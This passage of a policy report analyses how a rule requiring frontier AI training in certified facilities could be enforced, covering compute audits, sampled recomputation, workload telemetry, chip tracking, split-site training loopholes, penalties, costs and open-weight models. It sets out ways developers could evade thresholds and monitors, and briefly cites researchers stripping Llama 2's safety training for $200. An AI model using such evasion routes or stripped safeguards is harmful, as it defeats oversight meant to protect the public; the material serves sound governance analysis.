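Inspectors can only check the facilities they know about. A developer could avoid the requirement by understating a run's compute to make it appear below the threshold, or by training in an uncertified cluster without telling the regulator. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treat these as separate problems. An auditor can check a declared total by testing evidence that the developer or its compute provider supplies, but a regulator looking for an undeclared run first has to find the hardware or someone who knows about it.

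### Checking a declared total

The easiest check is to compare two estimates of a developer's compute. The developer calculates one from its hardware and the other from the number of weights and tokens, and the regulator checks whether they agree. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation, but they note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Near the threshold, a gap that small could hide a violation. If a developer declared 6 × 10²⁵ operations but used 1.1 × 10²⁶, the figures would differ by a factor of 1.8, which could be an ordinary error. A dishonest developer could also submit two false figures that agree. Regulators could start making this comparison immediately, but it would mainly catch careless developers.

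Electricity provides a third estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the power draw of a site with 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. The 100,000-chip run in the earlier example, which took about 694 hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, would therefore use:

100 megawatts × 694 hours ≈ 69,000 megawatt-hours

A developer that declared only half the compute it used would have to explain its electricity bill. It might have a good explanation, since chips also draw power when they work inefficiently. The meter reading is useful mainly because it comes from the utility, not the developer.

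If the developer rents its cluster, the provider's billing records are better evidence. They show how many chips the developer had and for how long, and Heim and colleagues consider them very difficult for a customer to falsify. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips rented for 30 days could perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed. If the customer declares a run of 6 × 10²⁵, the provider can ask the customer to account for the other 4.4 × 10²⁵. Counters inside the chips can narrow the estimate by recording how many instructions the chips executed.

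Providers already hold the billing data, so this check needs little new technology, and the obstacles are legal. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU could encourage developers to obtain these records voluntarily as proof of compliance. A facility requirement could make supplying them a condition of the certificate. If the developer owns the cluster, an outside inspector would have to collect the readings.

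Signed records can connect a declaration to a particular model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could sign, including the data, code, type of chip, and start and end times. The signature also covers a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so an inference site can confirm that the record matches the exact copy it received. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that trains a model and produces such a record automatically. So far it handles only tables and images, in tasks far simpler than training a leading language model.

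A signature proves who issued the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entries were true. Attestation helps because the evidence comes from the machine itself. Many chips in current use support it, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated the technique for proving facts about training in commercial data centers. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training, warns that attackers may get around the protection through flaws in the chip or the host machine.

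### Recomputing part of a run

An inspector can test the record by repeating some of the training. The developer keeps the code, checkpoints from throughout the run, and the data in the order the model saw it. The inspector picks a stretch between two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the first and compares the result with the second. The record also has to begin with random weights, and each stretch has to start where the previous one ended. Otherwise, the developer may have left out some of the training.

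*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two checks. The inspector needs to establish that the declared work produces the claimed result, and that nobody could fabricate a convincing record without doing that work. Rerunning parts of the work tests whether it produces the result. To judge whether the record could be fake, it helps to know how much computing power the developer had available to produce one, which is another reason to keep the provider's records.

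Random selection keeps the cost down. Suppose an inspector divides a run of 10²⁶ operations into 1,000 equal stretches, and a tenth of them are false. The chance that 44 random stretches include at least one false one is:

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99%

Repeating 44 stretches of the training run would take 4.4% of the original compute, or about $5.5 million for the $125 million run described earlier. If only one stretch in a thousand were false, these checks would probably miss it, so the inspector should also select stretches where the records look odd.

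The technique works in principle but is difficult to apply to large clusters. *OVIG* reports that optimised training systems rarely reproduce a result bit for bit, and that making them do so can raise costs or change the training. The inspector therefore has to accept small differences, and a cheater might hide something within that tolerance. Cryptographic proofs could show that a calculation was correct without repeating it, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

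Recomputing a training run also gives the inspector a copy of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes sending the whole training record to a data center that both sides trust. Under a facility requirement, that data center would also need to be certified. It would usually be safer for the inspector to work inside the facility where the training took place.

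### Shavit's design and what followed

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) combined several of these checks into an early design for monitoring training:

1. Each chip occasionally logs a snapshot, or a short fingerprint, of the part of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training.
3. Inspectors read the logs from a sample of chips and check that the declared training explains them, partly by repeating some of it.
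4. Authorities track chips through the supply chain, so that developers cannot train on chips nobody inspects.

The logs would be strong evidence because a large run uses so many chips. If a secret run used a tenth of a cluster's chips, a random sample of 44 chips' logs would again have a 99% chance of including at least one chip from the run. But the scheme needs chips that keep logs their owners cannot alter. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart estimated that logging weights on chips was one to five years away. Erben and colleagues judged that year that the full system would require cooperation from governments, chipmakers, compute providers and developers around the world.

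*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the hardware count the operations itself. The design, called FlexHEG, uses a secure "guarantee processor" to track the work done by AI chips. Whenever a chip passes on an intermediate result, the processor attaches a receipt for the operations that went into it. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights gives the model's total training compute, provided the system doesn't count shared work twice.

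FlexHEG would suit a facility requirement well. Its receipts would be tied to the model rather than the building, so they could cover training at several sites, and an inference site could use them to check whether a model it was about to host was above the threshold. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the framework as still in early design. A law that takes effect in the next few years should therefore rely on provider records and sample inspections. The law could require better hardware in new clusters once that hardware is on the market.

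### Telling training from inference

An uncertified cluster could lawfully run small models for customers, so its provider would need to notice if a customer was training a large one instead. Training looks different from outside because the software has to work out how to adjust each weight as well as produce an output, so it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference.

Heim and colleagues found in a 2024 review that software could tell different kinds of AI jobs apart with about 95% accuracy, but mostly in tests where nobody was trying to hide anything. They thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

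Three studies tested whether training could be detected when operators tried to hide it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the chip's electric current with an external probe. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also measured current. It first recorded the work the operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different.

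| Study | Hardware and data | Main result | Against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip, in machines with up to eight | 98.2% accuracy | Caught 43–87% in the hardest unfamiliar cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 other jobs | 97% accuracy | Caught at least 99% for three of four methods |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds |

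The results are encouraging, but none of the tests came close to the size of a leading cluster. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the operator would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A practical monitor would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many connected chips. A run large enough to matter should set these off, and Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips together.

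The monitor also needs protection from the people it is monitoring. A provider watching a tenant can usually trust its own sensors, but a cluster owner under suspicion could feed false readings to the inspector. Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-resistant hardware prevents this. With an outside probe, inspectors don't have to trust the chip, but they have to install the probe and keep the operator away from it. Kimpson found that a faulty recording of the declared work can disable the monitor without setting off an alarm. The inspector should therefore supervise the recording and regularly run known training to confirm that the monitor reacts.

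*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the difference between the two kinds of work may also shrink. Reinforcement learning, for example, already mixes them. A provider should therefore look first at how much computing power each customer had. A customer that never had enough for 10²⁶ operations can't have performed such a run on that provider's hardware, whatever its workload looked like. Only a few customers will have had enough, and the provider can ask them for an explanation.

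### Following chips and customers

Monitoring a cluster requires knowing that it exists, and sales records are a good place to start looking because so few companies make advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes collecting several years of records from manufacturers and distributors and having inspectors check a sample.

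Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could use public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A 29-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need about a tenth of those chips if they were as fast as H100s. The missing chips are probably spread among many owners, so their number limits how large a hidden cluster could be but isn't evidence that one exists.

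An ownership record also needs to include each chip's location. In one proposed check, a server in a known place sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This may be enough to show that a chip has left the country, but it can't distinguish a certified data centre from an uncertified one across the road. A server inside the certified building could set a tighter limit, though delays in the chip and network would still make the result less precise.

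Another proposal would make chips stop working unless the authorities periodically renewed their licences. A government could then enforce the requirement directly by renewing licences only for chips in certified facilities. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that current hardware has neither mechanism and that owners cannot add them to chips that lack suitable firmware. Older chips would therefore remain a gap for as long as they were useful.

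Rules on customer identity cover companies that rent chips rather than own them. In early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues would extend this to domestic customers that use enough computing power to train a leading model. They suggest checking these few customers as strictly as banks check risky clients, which can include investigating who ultimately owns the company. Stricter checks are needed because a determined customer can falsify a name and credit card.

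Identity checks do not help with a developer that owns its cluster. They can also fail if a customer trains part of a model with one provider and continues with another. Providers should therefore report how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computation it has used, because a customer with enough speed for a covered run can then be identified before it completes one. The regulator could then compare reports from different providers.

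### Satellites, electricity and insiders

Large AI data centers are very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put xAI's Colossus 2, the largest in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centers of about 10 megawatts, and Colossus 2 is roughly 95 times that size. The power lines and cooling equipment for such a site are visible in ordinary commercial satellite images.

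The smaller a site is, the more it looks like other buildings. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size with the time a site of that size would take to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed. The power figure in the top row is based on one kilowatt per chip, as in the other rows.

| H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
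| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Difficult to conceal | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years |

A single site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would therefore take years to complete a covered run. This strongly supports the requirement, as long as the threshold stays near 10²⁶ and training happens at one site.

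The 10-megawatt limit comes from one small study, in which a computer program identified every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the study did not test sites whose owners were hiding them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment might work even for 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

They also expect detection to fail before the other parts of enforcement as developers learn to do more with less compute. In the earlier example of algorithmic progress, after two years 10,000 chips could achieve in 32 days what once took 10²⁶ operations. A site of that size is right at the limit of what satellites can detect. Each time a government lowers its threshold to keep up with better algorithms, the rule will become harder to enforce.

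Electricity records can help where utilities cooperate. AI clusters draw a large, steady load, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. Unusual consumption is therefore a reason to send an inspector but doesn't prove that a site houses an AI cluster.

A large training run also needs engineers, technicians, suppliers and accountants, any of whom might report it. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Rahman suggests copying the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. He notes that the Senate has passed a bill to reward reports of illegal chip exports similarly. Whistleblower schemes work with the chips already in use, but they are much weaker against a foreign government whose employees cannot safely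 contact anyone abroad.

A released model's performance may also reveal a large training run. Larger runs usually produce better results, so Erben and colleagues suggest estimating the compute used to train a model from its test scores. This could identify a model that deserves an audit, but it couldn't prove a violation, because a good score might also come from a better algorithm or from imitating another company's model.

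### Training across several sites

Low-communication methods let several sites train one model without exchanging updates after every step. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then exchange a summary of how their copies have changed, average the changes and continue from the result. If they do this every 50 steps, they communicate one-fiftieth as often. They can also compress each update.

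As of May 2026, the largest published run of this type that Rahman found was Covenant-72B. The model has 72.7 billion weights and took 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, about 0.5% of 10²⁶. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so they lost little time to slow connections. The developers compressed the updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality.

Larger runs could be much less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. In Rahman's simulations, this wastes 10% to 85% of the compute, depending on model size and the number of copies. The simulations rely on experiments with at most 16 copies of fairly small models, so the estimates for leading models are uncertain. Rahman still concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using clusters below every proposed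 reporting limit, though at considerable extra cost.

It matters to the regulator who would split a training run across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes training across several large data centers from training that pools the hardware of many separate participants. A big company might use several data centers because no single place could supply enough electricity. Its sites would be large and visible, and the regulator would know whom to ask. A pooled project may have no single owner and nobody who can switch it off. Kryś and colleagues consider it unclear whether low-communication training can produce models that keep up with those of the leading developers.

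### How the law should count a split run

Critics of compute thresholds noticed this problem early. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article from about late 2024, argued that a limit for each facility would show developers how small to make each piece of a split training run. It said the leading American companies would probably not do this, but raised concerns about other actors.

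Suppose a law applied only to sites that perform 10²⁶ operations on one model or have a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A developer trains one model at four sites, each with 25,000 chips. The peak speed of each site is:

25,000 × 10¹⁵ = 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

That is a quarter of the speed limit. If splitting the run wastes a fifth of the compute, the developer needs 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations to match a single-site run of 10²⁶. At 40% of peak speed, this takes 36 days instead of 29, and each site performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. No site exceeds either threshold, although the model's total training compute is well above the training threshold. Each site would draw around 25 megawatts, so satellites could detect all four, but nobody would have to report what the sites were doing.

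| Drafting choice | Effect on the four-site run | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count operations at each site | Misses it | Rewards splitting |
| Count operations for each model, wherever they take place | Covers it from the first day, because the planned total is above the threshold | Depends on an honest declaration or on comparing providers' records |
| Register every cluster above 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | All four sites register | More owners have to register; misses smaller sites |
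| Add together all the clusters one company owns or rents | Treats the four as one cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP per second | A company may use subsidiaries or partners to hide the connection |

The duty to use certified facilities should depend on the model's total training compute, because the finished weights are equally valuable wherever they were trained. Every site that holds the weights during the run would need a certificate. The other two useful rules help the regulator find a developer that declares nothing. The lower registration threshold is the capacity, calculated earlier, of a cluster that could complete a covered run within a year.

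Rahman would also register clusters by the amount of memory on their AI chips, since a site with more memory can hold a larger model. Rahman estimates that setting the limit at the memory of just 16 H100s would raise the cost of evading a 10²⁵ threshold by about half. But a limit that low would probably create more paperwork than a facility requirement starting at 10²⁶ needs.

Rahman advises against restricting or monitoring internet connections between sites. Low-communication training can use less bandwidth than an ordinary household connection provides, and slowing everyone's internet to stop it would be far too costly. Rahman prefers surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and chip registries with location checks, but expects the registries and rewards to work less well against states than against private companies.

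A pooled project with hundreds of participants would still be hard to regulate. The law could place the duty on whoever coordinates the run and on anyone who knowingly contributes a registered cluster, but it might not reach anyone if the coordinators were anonymous and abroad. Pooled runs the size of Covenant-72B are too small for this gap to matter yet under a rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations.

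### Penalties

California's SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million for violations. That is less than 1% of the estimated $125 million cost of the training run, so a company might treat it as a small extra expense. To deter a company that thinks only about money, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed what the company would save. If training in an uncertified cluster saved $50 million and the regulator had a one-in-four chance of finding out, the fine would have to be more than $200 million. A maximum based on the cost of the run would work better than a fixed sum. It would also make whistleblower rewards more attractive, since 30% of $1 million may not make up for losing a career.

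The developer should bear the main penalty for an undeclared run or a false total, because it is the only company certain to know the whole plan. When a run is split among providers, each provider may see only an ordinary job. Executives who sign a declaration they know to be false should be personally liable.

A compute provider should be liable if it failed to check a large customer, ignored a clear warning or falsified its records, but not if a customer deceived it despite proper checks. If providers were liable for every hidden run, they might refuse small developers or demand access to every customer's code. Chip sellers should be liable for deliveries they failed to register, and cluster owners for chips they cannot account for.

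The law can also deny the developer the use of the model. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring any model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. Certified facilities could refuse to host a model without one, which would keep it out of most commercial services and might cost the developer far more than a fine. This would not stop a developer that had already published the weights or was running the model secretly for its own staff. When the regulator finds a secret model, it should be able to order the developer to move every copy to a certified facility immediately, before it decides on the fine.

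Honest mistakes should be penalized less, since even careful estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. A developer that discovers it has crossed the threshold, stops the run and reports it within a few days should pay a small fine or none. If it keeps training after discovering this, each further day should count as a separate violation.

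## Weighing the costs and side effects

Nobody can yet give legislators a reliable price for the facility requirement. There seems to be no public estimate of what an SL4 or SL5 data center would cost. Researchers have measured only one of the main sources of expense, the slowdown from encrypting data while chips use it. Drafters have to assume figures for the rest.

### Buildings and staff

Designing security into a data center is cheaper than adding it later, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 security experts. American operators increased their spending on physical assets by 40% from 2022 to 2024. They may have to refit any site they finish before a standard exists, or keep it for other work. A government could therefore save them money by publishing the standard years before the requirement takes effect.

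*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) argues that adding controls to a general-purpose site has "limited upside" and favours a special-purpose design with fixed software and few people on site. Having fewer staff saves wages and leaves fewer people for a foreign agency to recruit. But the owner would struggle to find another use for the building if customers lost interest in the model it held. RAND acknowledges that similar restrictions limit the general use of its SL5 design.

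The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would change ordinary offices too. Any computer that can reach protected information over the network would have to be inside a hardened area. A researcher in San Francisco would need a soundproofed room without windows or wireless devices. A company could save money by giving fewer people access, but employees without access could not work on the model directly.

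The draft's two-person rule for protected areas would raise staffing costs. A week has 168 hours, and an employee works perhaps 34 of them after holidays and training, so keeping a pair on duty around the clock takes ten people. At an assumed $200,000 each, they cost $2 million a year. A 100,000-chip cluster might need five pairs on duty to keep up with repairs, which would cost $10 million a year. If fully rented at $1.80 per chip-hour, that cluster would bring in about $1.58 billion a year, so the extra staff would cost 0.6% of its revenue. A site with 1,000 chips would bring in $15.8 million at the same rate, and keeping one pair on duty would cost 13% of that.

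### The slowdown from encryption

In most tests, confidential computing, which protects a model while it runs, slows inference only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a performance loss of less than 5% for most typical requests to a language model. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine with Nvidia's newer B200, changing only the security settings, and found a low single-digit percentage loss when the system was configured correctly. Nvidia reports minimal losses on its B300 once a service is running steadily. Nvidia sells the technology, and several of the 2024 researchers worked for Phala, which sells services based on it, but the results are consistent.

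The chip itself barely slows down. In Phala's tests on a B300, matrix multiplication, the main calculation in a language model, ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data between the protected part of the server and the chip, because transfers have to wait for one another. A service that often moves data back and forth will slow down more than one that keeps everything in the chip's memory.

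Training could slow down more, because chips constantly exchange updates and may have to encrypt and decrypt each one. NVIDIA offers a mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 chips that improves performance by leaving the direct links between the chips unencrypted, at some risk that an attacker could tap those links. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found only one earlier public study that measured several H100-generation chips working together.

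There seem to be no public measurements of how much encryption slows training on clusters of thousands of chips. If it made the 29-day training run in the earlier example 5% longer, it would add a day and a half and about $6 million. A 30% increase would add almost nine days and $37.5 million. The regulator should commission a test on a large cluster before requiring encryption for training.

### Delay and friction

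Leaving chips idle could cost far more than slowing them down. If a finished 100,000-chip cluster waited 90 days for its certificate, the owner would lose about $389 million in rent, three times the cost of the training run. Reviewing the facility during construction would avoid most of that loss. Slow approval can also weaken security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study of compliance schemes in other industries, reports that delays at FedRAMP led some federal agencies to use uncertified cloud services.

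Researchers would lose smaller amounts of time to measures such as the SL5 draft's screening of outside data and testing of code. These restrictions would also affect safety research and could slow some of it. Thiergart and colleagues list interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, among the tasks that need direct access to the weights.

If a company's 500 researchers each lost a tenth of their time to security procedures, the company would lose the work of 50 people. It could afford to hire 50 more, but they would not necessarily make up the lost time in a close race. A rule that covers every leading developer in a country has one advantage over voluntary security, which is that it slows them all in the same way, though foreign competitors would still gain.

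### What each percentage point costs

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Raising that total by 1% would cost about $7 billion. But the total includes Amazon's warehouses and many data centers that would never hold a covered model. The table shows how the annual cost depends on the share of the spending that goes into certified facilities and on how much the standard adds to it. All the percentages in the table are assumptions.

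| Share in certified facilities | Standard adds 1% | Standard adds 5% | Standard adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.7 billion | $3.6 billion | $14.5 billion |
| 50% | $3.6 billion | $18.1 billion | $72.5 billion |
| 100% | $7.3 billion | $36.3 billion | $145 billion |

The top row is probably the most realistic for a rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations, at least at first. Chips and servers account for much of the cost of an AI data center, and better walls and guards do not make them more expensive, so a 20% increase seems too high for SL3. It could be too low for SL5, which needs hardware that nobody sells yet.

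Whether $7 billion a year is worth paying depends on the harm it prevents. If the rule lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, it would break even if the catastrophe caused $725 billion of damage. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, the damage would have to exceed $7 trillion. A severe pandemic could plausibly cost that much, but a theft that only helped a competitor catch up by a few months probably would not.

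Cheaper policies would provide some of the same security. Mitch and colleagues compare mandatory government standards with three alternatives: a security condition for selling AI to federal agencies, certification run by the industry, and voluntary cooperation. They expect mandatory standards to give the most security and impose the heaviest burden. The federal condition would cover only companies that want government business, and overly strict terms could drive those companies away. These ratings are judgements based on case studies and 17 interviews, few of them with current employees of AI developers. Still, a federal condition could be a useful way to measure the costs before Congress imposed them on everyone.

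### Who could still take part

Whether a company is shut out depends mostly on whether it trains large models or rents out chips.

| Participant | Likely position | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up training small models | Below the threshold | None until its models grow |
| Start-up training a covered model | Rents a certified cluster | Price and waiting time |
| University | Trains below the threshold and uses covered models remotely | No direct access to the weights |
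| Smaller compute provider | Certifies part of a site or gives up covered work | Fixed costs |
| Large cloud company | Certifies several sites | Few, and it may gain market power |

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that no university laboratory or start-up would train a model with 10²⁶ operations, because renting the computing power would cost at least $100 million. That is still a fair assumption for universities, but some AI start-ups now raise billions. The price is also falling, and at the rate Erben and colleagues estimate, a $125 million run would cost about $51 million after three years. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a threshold set high today could eventually cover much of the industry.

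Heim and colleagues expected their proposed duties for compute providers to have a limited effect on competition, because the duties would apply only to the largest providers and customers. However, they mainly proposed records and checks, which cost much less than hardened buildings. They also noted that American and British regulators were already examining the close ties between cloud companies and AI developers.

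Security rules have kept small companies out of other markets. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms with fewer than 50 employees find the rules for defence contractors a serious barrier, and some avoid defence work. The government has responded with free advice and training. Similar support would help a small compute provider with the paperwork but would not pay for guards. The provider might do better to rent space in someone else's certified building and run its own servers there.

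Customers can safely share a building only if they cannot reach one another's systems. SecurityWeek reports that some new AI data centers accept processors with weaker isolation because of chip shortages. If a standard required each covered customer to have its own machines, small customers would pay more, but a flaw in the isolation would not expose their model weights to another customer.

Large cloud companies would probably certify their sites first, and they could charge more until others caught up. A 20% increase in rent would add $25 million to the $125 million run, and much of that could go to profit instead of security. These companies also develop AI or have invested in companies that do, so they could favour their own projects or learn about a rival's plans from its bookings. The law could require certified providers to offer capacity on published terms and to keep customers' records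 away from their own AI teams. A government could also reserve certified capacity for universities and new companies.

Certification might help some smaller providers. IAPS points out that a recognised standard would let a company prove the quality of its security to customers, investors and insurers. A careful small provider may now lose business to a famous one because customers cannot compare their defences. But small providers would benefit only if assessors got to them, and an understaffed inspectorate might deal first with the companies that have the most sites.

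### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Proposals to secure weights usually don't cover them, and Thiergart called them "a whole other situation". A facility requirement has to cover them, because it bans publishing the weights unless the law makes an exemption. With an exemption, criminals and foreign governments can download the weights the rule was meant to keep from them.

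The best open models trailed the best closed ones noticeably in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one score, gave Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 a 58. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, according to SiliconANGLE. That gap is about 12 points, but it would have been only 7 against the closed models that led earlier that month. The scores can't be converted directly into months of lag, and they don't show whether training any of the open models took more than 10²⁶ operations.

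The case for the requirement depends heavily on the length of the delay. If a published model matches a guarded one a year later, a criminal who cannot steal the guarded model can wait and use the published one. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may delay access to a capability rather than prevent it, and that society should use the time to prepare. A year could be enough to fix vulnerable software or improve screening of orders for dangerous DNA. Without such preparation, the requirement would only have postponed the harm, at considerable cost.

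Supporters of a ban on publishing model weights point out that a release is permanent and that users can remove a model's safety training. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed it from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200, after which the model answered most of the harmful requests it was given. They also compare published weights with nuclear secrets. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the nuclear material, whereas someone with a model's weights can skip training, the most expensive step.

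Defenders of open models argue that publication lets universities study a model directly and lets companies adapt it without sending their data to a competitor. Publication also limits the market power that a facility requirement could give to large cloud companies, so a ban would remove one of the main remedies for that side effect. Many defenders also doubt the danger. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of catastrophe from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Models have become far more capable since then, so his remark is weak evidence about 2026 models, but the benefits of openness do not depend on whether he was right.

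Drafters have several options.

| Rule for publication | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid it above the training threshold | Simple and consistent with guarding the weights | Bans harmless models too |
| Exempt all published models | Keeps the benefits of openness | Lets a developer avoid the cost of certified inference by publishing |
| Allow it after a fixed delay | Gives defenders time | The delay may be too short for some dangers and needlessly long for others |
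| Allow it after tests, or once an equally capable model is public | Bans only models that add to the danger | A mistake is irreversible |

The last option is the best compromise. Testers should first remove the model's safety training, because some users certainly will. Until the regulator approves publication, the weights should stay in certified facilities, even if the developer always intended to release them. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule during training by announcing a release and cancelling it later.

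Comparing the model with those already public also limits the harm to domestic developers. The three open models above come from Chinese companies, and an American ban would not remove them from the internet. But this comparison lets the least cautious developer in the world set the standard for everyone else.

### Whether certified sites would be safer

Keeping a model at fewer sites usually reduces the risk of theft. In the earlier example, 30 sites with a 1% yearly risk each gave a 26% chance of losing the model. With five sites at the same risk per site, the chance would be 5%. Critics argue that a facility requirement would gather the most valuable models in a few places and reveal to attackers where they are. The Foundation for American Innovation already describes leading training sites as an unprecedented concentration of value. Attackers could concentrate on the five sites, but the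 risk at each would have to rise almost sixfold, to about 5.9%, for theft to be as likely as with 30.

The objection is stronger for sabotage, because destroying one of five equal sites removes a fifth of the service, compared with about 3% for one of 30. A thief who breaks into a building shared by several developers might also take more than one model. Each developer should therefore keep its own encryption keys and machines, and important services should have spare capacity elsewhere. The regulator's files would be another attractive target, since they could describe the defences of every certified site. Inspectors could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive plans on site without taking copies.

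A shared standard could also give every site the same weakness. If every site bought the same approved encryption device, an attacker who found a flaw in it could use it everywhere. Many data centers already have this problem because so few companies make AI hardware. A good standard can reduce it by requiring a variety of suppliers. For connections between SL5 sites, Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

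Outdated standards are harder to fix. Mitch and colleagues cite a federal review of chemical plant rules, which found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years. AI hardware changes much faster than a chemical plant, so a facility standard that went as long without revision would be useless. Annual reviews and emergency amendments would help if the regulator had enough experts to write them.

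The most serious security objection is that companies may work to pass the audit instead of keeping attackers out. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, and companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, warns against copying credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. Lorica would prefer a testing organisation like Underwriters Laboratories, which has its own standards and long experience of how products fail.

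Companies that assess themselves do no better. Mitch and colleagues report that American health care providers mostly assessed themselves until officials began auditing them and found that many lacked basic protection for patients' records. A 2019 audit of defence contractors also found missing security controls. Unannounced break-in attempts are harder to prepare for than a checklist. The National Security Agency and CISA already offer free testing to defence contractors.

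This evidence does not prove that certification makes companies safer overall. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which kind of scheme produces the best security, because too little data on breaches and defences is public. IAPS adds that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Legislators should therefore expect certification to reduce the risk by an unknown amount, and should require operators to report break-ins confidentially so that the next review has better evidence.

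### What a government could do with the certificate

A government that can withdraw a certificate can stop a company's large training runs and deployments. Officials might delay an inspection to punish a critic, or offer quick approval if a company changes how its model answers political questions. Established companies could also lobby for requirements that only they can afford. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing power could help those in power suppress dissent or favour powerful corporations. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic shows how fast officials can act, though it does not show bad faith.

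In the United States, a ban on publishing model weights would almost certainly be challenged in court. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the constitutional right to free speech protects computer source code. Whether it also protects weights is unsettled, because they are billions of numbers that no one can read as an explanation of anything. A requirement to guard unpublished weights would be easier to defend.

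Sastry and colleagues propose that rules on computing power exempt small-scale computing, and that the government intervene in advance only when the possible harm is too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so a narrow rule need not affect ordinary computers. They also recommend yearly reviews, public comment on new rules, independent inspectors within the regulator, public reports and appeals to the courts. The table applies these safeguards to a facility certificate.

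| Possible abuse | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
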